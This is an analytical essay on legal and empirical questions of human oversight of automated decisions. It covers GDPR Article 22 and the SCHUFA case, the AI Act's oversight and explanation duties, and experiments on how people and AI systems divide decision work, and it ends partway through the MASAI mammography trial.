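Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) sets out three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

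Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice made it much harder for an organisation to avoid this restriction by having an employee press the last button and say that a person decided.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, but SCHUFA only outlined its method, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always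 led to refusal.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA knows, but would not have to explain them to the applicant.

The judgment sets no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Laux and Ruschemeier read it as covering the whole lending process, so a decision can count as automated even if the employee who makes it has real power to decide otherwise. This reading matters beyond credit because hospitals and welfare agencies may also buy scores from someone else and nearly always act on them.

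The United Kingdom has since replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

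In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

### A lender whose staff confirm 99 percent of scores

Suppose a lender in the EU receives 10,000 loan applications a year. Its own software scores each applicant and recommends approving or refusing the loan. Staff confirm 9,900 recommendations and change 100, and the lender says its staff make the decisions.

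The 99 percent figure looks bad for the lender. It resembles the pattern in SCHUFA, where a poor score almost always led to refusal. Here, though, one company does both the scoring and the lending, so the direct question is whether its final decision is solely automated. Green notes that European and British regulators also warn in their guidance that a process may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often.

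Staff who agree with the software 99 percent of the time may be reviewing its recommendations well or badly. Suppose they change 100 of 10,000 recommendations, and an audit finds that only those 100 rested on a mistake in the file, such as somebody else's debt. Staff then caught every error. Suppose instead that the audit finds 800 such mistakes, and that staff corrected 60 of them and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in their other 40 changes. They then followed 740 of 800 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 92.5 percent.

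The lender should count reversed refusals separately, because refusals do most of the harm. If the software recommended refusing 2,000 people and staff approved 100 of them, staff reversed 5 percent of the refusals. If all 100 changes instead turned approvals into refusals, none of the 2,000 people the software rejected got a loan.

The legal question is how staff decided, rather than whether they were right, so neither rate fully answers it. An employee who studies a file and wrongly agrees with the software has still made a decision. A court would want to know whether staff saw anything besides the score, had time to consider it and were free to depart from it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. The system's logs may also record whether anyone opened the bank statements. If employees need a manager's permission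 to change a recommendation but not to confirm one, they have little real freedom to disagree. The EDPS adds that people may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

The lender's history may contain a better test. Suppose it raised the pass mark from 60 to 65 one Monday. If staff approved nearly everyone who scored between 60 and 64 the week before and refused nearly everyone in that range the week after, their own reading of the files made little difference. The lender could also give staff 200 old files with the scores removed. If they often reach a different decision from the one they confirmed when they could see the score, their confirmation was not an independent judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect re-enactments like this to be too slow and costly for most legal disputes. They also point out that a single decision is rarely enough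 to show automation bias, so records of many decisions are likely to be the main evidence.

Under the GDPR, the lender must be able to show that it complies. It would probably fail to show that people made the decisions if staff agreed with the system 99 percent of the time, typically spent 15 seconds on a review and left no sign that they had opened the files. If staff spent ten minutes on each proposed refusal and recorded reasons that went beyond the score, the lender would have a reasonable case.

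The lending could still be lawful if the lender lost. The lender could try to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract, or ask applicants for consent, and in either case provide human review to those who want it. That might serve applicants better, because a few employees with time to investigate contested refusals can do more for them than a larger group confirming 10,000 scores.

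In Britain the lender would ask much the same question about its staff, but the answer would matter less because the lender could automate the decision without relying on an exception, as long as it used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards.

### The duty to oversee

The AI Act regulates the design of AI systems and divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts.

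*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

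Deployers have a shorter list of duties. *Article 26* in the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisation chart naming the person will not be enough to document this.

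As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find it odd that automation bias is the only one. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, although it can also lead an overseer to the wrong answer, and the legislative history does not explain the choice. Legislators may prefer an overseer who wrongly rejects a machine's advice to one who wrongly follows it, because the first at least keeps people in charge. But a cautious provider could then design its system to encourage doubt, and applicants would lose out whenever a doubtful officer overturned a correct approval.

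It is also awkward that the duty to make awareness of automation bias possible falls on the provider, because the bias occurs in the deployer's office, and the deployer controls the workload, training and time for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have a matching duty, because nobody can say what training Article 26 requires without considering the bias that Article 14 names. Their interpretation is plausible, but the Act does not say this explicitly.

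Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the requirement just by adding a warning to the manual. Skitka's experiments suggest that this might satisfy the requirement that people be "aware" without changing their behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, and they would judge a measure by whether it makes automation bias less likely. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers could not keep using remedies that researchers had found useless.

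Enforcing this would be hard even with good records, because people may disagree about what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a hiring tool's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's and the tool fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. An overseer who lets the result stand may have relied too heavily on the tool or made a defensible judgment.

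None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start in August 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. This category covers benefits and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

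If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Private lenders have no such deadline, so a credit model that a lender installs in November 2027 and does not significantly change could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it runs, though the GDPR would still apply to it.

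The omnibus also weakened a duty already in effect, which required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level.

A provider can also avoid the high-risk rules by assessing its own system and concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system does not influence a human assessment that is already complete. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support people may still sway them, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so a credit scorer could not use it.

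The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to United States federal agencies in April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This definition can include decisions that an official signs, which a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions might not. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had a year to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. A memorandum is easier to withdraw than a statute and gives a claimant less to rely on in court.

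### Explanation and review

A person who receives a refusal may not know that an AI system played a part in it. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this involves in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had actually used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. The agency must show anything it considers a trade secret to the regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

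This right applies only if the decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in one respect, because it covers significant decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer at the benefits agency who really did consider the file would still have to explain how they used the score.

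A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems. That may underrate its value to people whose cases an official considered, since the GDPR right mostly does not cover them. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. A letter attributing a refusal to "several factors, including an automated assessment" would fail that test, because the claimant could not tell whether the factors were true.

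It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. White & Case point out that the omnibus postponed only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III and do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover.

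From December 2027, public bodies and credit scorers will also have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says the assessment must cover, among other things, who the system will affect, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. The benefits agency will have written much of this already if it recorded its reasons for choosing the system.

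Rights to a review, like rights to an explanation, work only for people who use them. Green notes that the harm has usually happened by the time someone asks for a human to intervene, that the remedy can be slow, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask. A family that cannot pay its rent in March gets limited help from an appeal it wins in September. An agency that relies on reviews should therefore also examine some refusals that nobody has contested.

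### Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these rules assume that a person who can overrule an AI system will catch its mistakes. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that policymakers adopted this assumption without evidence. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

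Green thinks all three approaches to human oversight fail. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Policies that give reviewers discretion give them real power, but in the experiments and court data he cites, people tend to use it in the wrong cases. Policies that demand meaningful involvement usually require reviewers to be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the other information. Green argues that many reviewers can already disagree with the system but do no better, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that people keep relying too much on automation even after training.

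An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to detect its bad predictions, which is part of why oversight is difficult. Checking a prediction without knowing how the algorithm reached it can be harder than making one from scratch.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the risk tool COMPAS when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory. There is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, so the court needed to ask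 whether it was good enough to do that.

Green makes a similar point about regulators who want to see regular overrides. Our lender could lower its 99 percent agreement rate by telling staff to overturn 500 recommendations, but applicants might be worse off if staff picked the wrong ones. Green says that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that staff must override it often, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

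His more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. The promise of a human check reassures the public and makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody would accept on its own. It also lets agency leaders and vendors blame the person doing the check when the tool fails.

Green would replace the general trust in human oversight with a two-stage process for high-stakes systems. In the first stage, the agency justifies the system in writing. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as police facial recognition in his view, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

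| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also produce evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination before launch, first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The agency also needs a plan to monitor how staff use the system after launch.

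In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and must approve the system before the agency may use it. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's consent before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a process like the one for new US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

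The critique of the rules is convincing on the burden of proof. An agency that claims its staff will catch errors can test that claim fairly cheaply, and Green found no policy that required such a test before launch. M-25-21 now requires testing before use, and Article 14 would come close to requiring it if courts adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective". Neither clearly requires an experiment with the reviewers.

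Green's evidence supports the weaker conclusion that reviewers often fail under the usual arrangements. He accepts that better arrangements might help and says that how much they could help is an open empirical question. He also cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

The default in Green's table is also questionable. When evidence is missing, he mostly leaves the decision to people alone, but the New York bail study suggests that their record may be just as poor. Courts don't have to prove that unaided judges decide well before letting them continue. A fairer rule would apply the same test to the existing process. Public approval also takes time, and a council that had to vote on every minor tool would soon stop reading the reports. That is a reason to reserve public approval for high-stakes uses, as Green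 proposes.

### Medical AI with little oversight

If clinicians cannot reliably catch an AI system's mistakes, another option is to require systems that are safe without their help. The law professor W. Nicholson Price proposes this for some medical AI. Developers would have to test a system on the assumption that clinicians provide little oversight, and regulators would judge it on that basis. In an article quoted by the EDPS, Price, Rebecca Crootof and Margot Kaminski warn that hybrid systems can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which slow, biased people interfere with a consistent machine and an inflexible machine interferes with human judgment.

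The case against requiring a clinician to check every result is strongest where no expert is available. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease in people with diabetes. A primary-care clinic can use it without an eye specialist to read the images. The trial behind the decision analysed 819 patients, and the system detected 87 percent of those with disease beyond the mild stage and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. If a clinician had to check every result, the clinic would need either the specialist it lacks or a signature from someone who cannot read the images.

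Testing a product without a competent overseer also makes its limits easier to see. If a developer's safety case assumes an attentive radiologist, the system may be much less safe in a small hospital at night. Price's approach partly overlaps with Green's, since in Green's table the algorithm decides only when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Green warns that too much human involvement in those cases could make decisions worse.

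One objection to removing the clinician is accountability, since patients can complain about a doctor and a court can question one. If a system misses a disease and no clinician has approved the result, the patient needs to know whether the developer or the clinic is responsible. The objection is serious until the law settles that question, but it is a poor reason to keep a clinician who cannot detect the error, because they would be held responsible for something they could not have prevented. A regulator could instead make the developer or the clinic accept liability as a condition of approval.

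Dignity is another concern. Some philosophers hold that justice to an individual requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical questions and personal circumstances, and Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. This concern carries more weight when a decision passes judgment on a person, such as finding that someone is an unfit parent or has lied to get benefits, than when a machine reads a retinal scan, which few patients would find insulting. People judged in this way can still object that nobody considered them, even if the algorithm rarely makes mistakes.

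The right to be heard is harder to set aside, because it also exists partly to make decisions accurate. A claimant may know something that is not in the file, for example that the second income on record belongs to a former partner who moved out. A system that does well on average in every test can still be wrong about her. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because someone with no other income may be unable to live while waiting for an appeal.

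The timing of that hearing matters more than the number of people who check the file. An officer who approves a refusal in 15 seconds, using the same records as the software, has not heard the claimant. The benefits agency could respect the right by having an officer with the power to change the outcome contact the claimant before it refuses a claim or stops a payment. No one would need to review the claims it pays in full.

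## Choosing which cases go to people and which to the AI

An agency that may lawfully use AI still has to decide how much of the work to give it. Officers could decide all 10,000 claims with the AI's recommendation in front of them, or the AI could settle most claims alone and leave the rest to officers. On average in experiments, people and AI working together did better than people alone, but worse than the more accurate of the two working alone. Putting both on every case is therefore not necessarily safer, even though each might catch the other's mistakes.

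### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g* because the experiments scored performance in different ways. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose officers at the benefits agency get 80 claims in 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.5 would mean that officers with AI get 85 right on average. If the officers' scores varied less, with a standard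 deviation of 4, the same *g* would mean they get only 82 right. An agency therefore needs to know how much its own staff's scores vary before it can use a pooled *g* to estimate the improvement it would see.

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The results were similar, with a *g* of 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the two.

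Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, are relevant to that second figure. To test for synergy, researchers have to run the AI by itself on the same task, and most did not. The 2024 analysis left out experiments without that comparison, but the update includes them. The other 1,784 results can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

The update's negative result is fairly robust, since it shrinks to −0.20 but stays negative when eight outlying experiments are left out. The figure for augmentation may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts the result in a particular office.

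Some of that variation depends on who is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, and in two of them the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the AI would have been more accurate without them. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

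The kind of task mattered too. With combinations, performance fell when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as the agency's officers do. It rose when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In nearly all the experiments from before 2024, the AI and the person each made the complete decision and the person had the final say. Only three gave them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed some synergy on average, but they are too few to rule out chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour showed both more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. (Explanations from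 the AI went with more augmentation in the update, but made no significant difference in 2024.)

An agency can divide the work within a case, for instance by having the AI read payslips while an officer judges whether the claimant's account makes sense. It can also divide whole cases through *selective automation*, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to people.

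### Finding the boundary

The agency then needs to know how confident is confident enough. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to find out that does not require a theory of why people use AI badly. It works for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false:

1. Calibrate the AI, so that when it gives a statement a 70 percent chance of being true, about 70 percent of such statements are true. Call this probability *x*.
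2. Show *x* to people, let them look into the case and decide, and record how often they are right at each value of *x*. This gives a curve, *V*(*x*).
3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. It would answer "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.
4. Automate the cases where *V*(*x*) is lower than the AI's accuracy, and pass the others to people.

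A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI's probability, because they could always follow it. The method is useful because real people do not always follow it when they should.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 online participants. Each participant judged whether 30 statements derived from Wikipedia were true, while seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could search the web, which the AI could not, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They got 73.5 percent right overall, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by copying the AI.

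Despite that near-tie, the results differed greatly between cases. People did worse than the AI when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between.

When the AI gives a statement a 50 percent chance of being true (*x* = 0.5), its answer alone would be a guess. People who saw that figure were right 62 percent of the time, so passing 100 such statements to people yields 12 more correct answers. When the AI gives a statement a 24 percent chance of being true, it will be right 76 percent of the time if it answers "false" by itself. People who saw the 24 percent figure were right about 73 percent of the time, so passing 100 of these statements to people loses about three correct answers and takes up their time.

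People did worse on the cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but this seems to have hurt their accuracy very little.

The shape of the accuracy curve determines what to tell people about the cases they receive. Here the curve was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. The average of people's accuracy at 0.4 and at 0.6 is then at least as high as their accuracy at 0.5, so merging the two into "about 0.5" doesn't improve accuracy. The best policy was to show the exact probability. If people had made much less effort when the AI seemed sure, the curve could have bent the other way, and hiding some of the AI's assessments might have helped.

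In September 2024 Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies on new participants:

| Who decides | What people see about the AI's view | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Nothing | 74.7% |
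| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact probability | 74.9% |

The first stage's predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of all five results. The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, and almost all of that gain came from giving people the right cases. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

If an institution has to let people decide every case, the AI's view is well worth showing to them, since doing so raised accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent. Showing that view as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing an exact figure.

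The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which was not quite true. People who saw no probability did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too. The assumption would fail badly if people and the AI relied on exactly the same evidence, because people would then have nothing to add when the AI was unsure.

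### When the AI improves

GPT-4o is now an old model. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues kept the human curve from 2024 and recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, the model alone got 86.4 percent of statements right. People would get 83.0 percent right if they decided every case after seeing the model's probability. The best division of cases would reach 86.7 percent.

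That division still sends 13.9 percent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o. An institution would be paying for those reviews to gain about three correct answers in a thousand. The gain is small because most of the statements it sends to people lie close to the boundary, where people and the AI do about equally well.

Nobody tested people with the newer model, and people might follow it more readily if they knew how good it was. The model's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

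People have few advantages over the AI when they fact-check from Wikipedia, because the AI can search for the same evidence. But an agency's officer can telephone a landlord and learn something that is in no database, so the agency should expect its own curve to look different. It can draw that curve from its records if it keeps, for each case, the AI's probability, the officer's decision and the result of a later audit.

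It would also have to count costs rather than errors, because wrongly stopping a valid claim costs €4,000 and paying an improper one costs €2,000. Let *x* be the chance that a claim is improper. Paying it automatically costs 2,000*x* on average, and stopping it automatically costs 4,000(1 − *x*). Before the agency had AI, officers caught half the improper claims and wrongly stopped 3 percent of the valid ones. Suppose these rates still hold and are the same for every *x*. An officer's decision then costs 1,000*x* + 120(1 − *x*) on average, before counting the officer's time.

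When *x* is 2 percent, automatic payment costs €40 on average and an officer's decision costs about €138, because officers stop a few valid claims. When *x* is 60 percent, paying is still the cheaper automatic choice, but it costs €1,200, compared with €648 for an officer's decision. On these figures, officers should decide claims when *x* is between about 11 and 80 percent. This range reaches closer to 0 than to 100 percent because officers seldom stop a valid claim but miss half the improper ones. The range also depends on the cost of each mistake, and would run from about 6 to 66 percent if both mistakes cost the same.

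### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have developed algorithms that learn from data which cases to pass to a person, an approach called *learning to defer*. The designer first chooses the *coverage*, the share of cases the AI will decide alone. The algorithm scores each case for how safely the AI can decide it. If coverage is 90 percent, the algorithm uses cases held back from training to find the cutoff that 10 percent of them score below, then passes any new case that scores below it to a person.

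*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of calculating the deferral score, which is used to decide whether a case goes to a person or to the AI. The simplest uses the AI's confidence in its own answer. The second trains another model to predict human errors and compares its prediction with the AI's confidence. The third trains the AI and the deferral score together.

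Predicting human errors, as well as using the AI's confidence, matters when people and the AI find the same cases difficult. Suppose the AI has 60 percent confidence in its reading of a blurred payslip, and officers read such payslips correctly only 55 percent of the time. An algorithm that uses only the AI's confidence may send the payslip to an officer, who is more likely to misread it. An algorithm that also predicts human errors can leave the payslip with the AI.

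All three methods tended to defer too many cases of whichever kind was rare in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the algorithms decided 90 percent of cases themselves, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed lungs. It is sensible for an AI to have low confidence on cases that were rare in training, but the people who review the deferred cases then get a very unusual mix.

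To test whether the mix of cases affects people's judgment, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 online participants classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each class, while others saw a set in which 90 percent of the images belonged to one class. People did worse on whichever class was more common. They correctly identified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies in the balanced set, but only 62 percent when smooth galaxies made up 90 percent of the set.

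This is the reverse of the problem in airport screening, where people miss weapons because they hardly ever see one. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants started to doubt themselves, like students who have answered "B" six times in a row on a multiple-choice test. In the lopsided sets, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs who got no feedback, so experienced officers may not react the same way.

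Still, people may be less accurate on deferred cases than on ordinary ones. If the agency's AI deferred 1,000 claims to officers and 450 of them were improper, officers used to seeing one improper claim in ten would face nearly one in two. The agency should tell officers about the higher rate and measure their accuracy on the deferred claims.

A related mistake is to predict how people will do with AI from how they do without it. In the fact-checking study, people's unaided results implied they would get 61 percent right on statements the AI rated probably false and 74 percent on those it rated probably true. With a signal from the AI, they got 73 and 78 percent.

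### Counting the same evidence twice

If people do see the AI's view, they have to combine it with their own. *Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating the two views as independent when they rest on some of the same evidence. For example, an officer might find undeclared earnings in a payroll database, see that the AI has also flagged the claim, and take the flag as confirmation. If the AI flagged the claim because of the same payroll entry, the officer has learned nothing new, and if the entry belongs to someone else with the same name, both are wrong.

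*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much it can matter whether a doctor and an AI make independent errors. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If we know only that one of them flagged a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if the AI flagged the patient only because of a shadow the doctor had already noticed, the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who believes it is 83 percent may order a treatment the patient does not need.

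Amin and colleagues define *overlap* as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The effect of the advice is the value of its new information minus the loss from the person using the advice badly. When overlap is high, there is little new information to offset that loss, so even accurate advice can do harm.

Suppose an officer estimates a claimant's income by averaging ten independent and equally reliable clues, and the AI averages five other such clues. Weighting the two estimates by their number of clues gives an average squared error a third lower than that of the officer's estimate alone. But if the AI's five clues are among the officer's ten, the same calculation counts them twice, and the error is about 11 percent higher than that of the officer's estimate alone.

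Amin and colleagues modelled mathematically what happens as an AI improves while people keep making this mistake. When overlap is low, the AI's advice helps people at first, but later the AI alone does better than people using its advice. When overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, advice from a stronger one improves them, and eventually the AI alone does better. When overlap is high, the advice is never worth giving, and the institution should switch directly from people alone to the AI alone. The model assumes an idealised decision-maker who never learns. Amin and colleagues note that teaching people to use AI better would delay the point at which the AI should take over.

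*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's predictions as independent of what they already knew, and also gave them too little weight.

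The fact-checking paper estimates how much weight people give to the AI and to their own evidence. Its formula multiplies the log-odds from each source by a weight and adds the results. If the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's prediction 0.26, so a radiologist with no view of her own would treat an AI probability of 90 percent as about 64 percent. The amateur fact-checkers gave their own evidence too much weight, at 1.6, and the AI's prediction 0.8.

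A radiologist should discount an AI prediction when it repeats what she has already seen and rely on it when it adds something. Giving every prediction too little weight ignores this distinction, so it does not cancel out the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

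### The Swedish mammography trial

A much larger trial found that radiologists and AI could work together very well. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

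*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or below, and two read the 7.2 percent that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.

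| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

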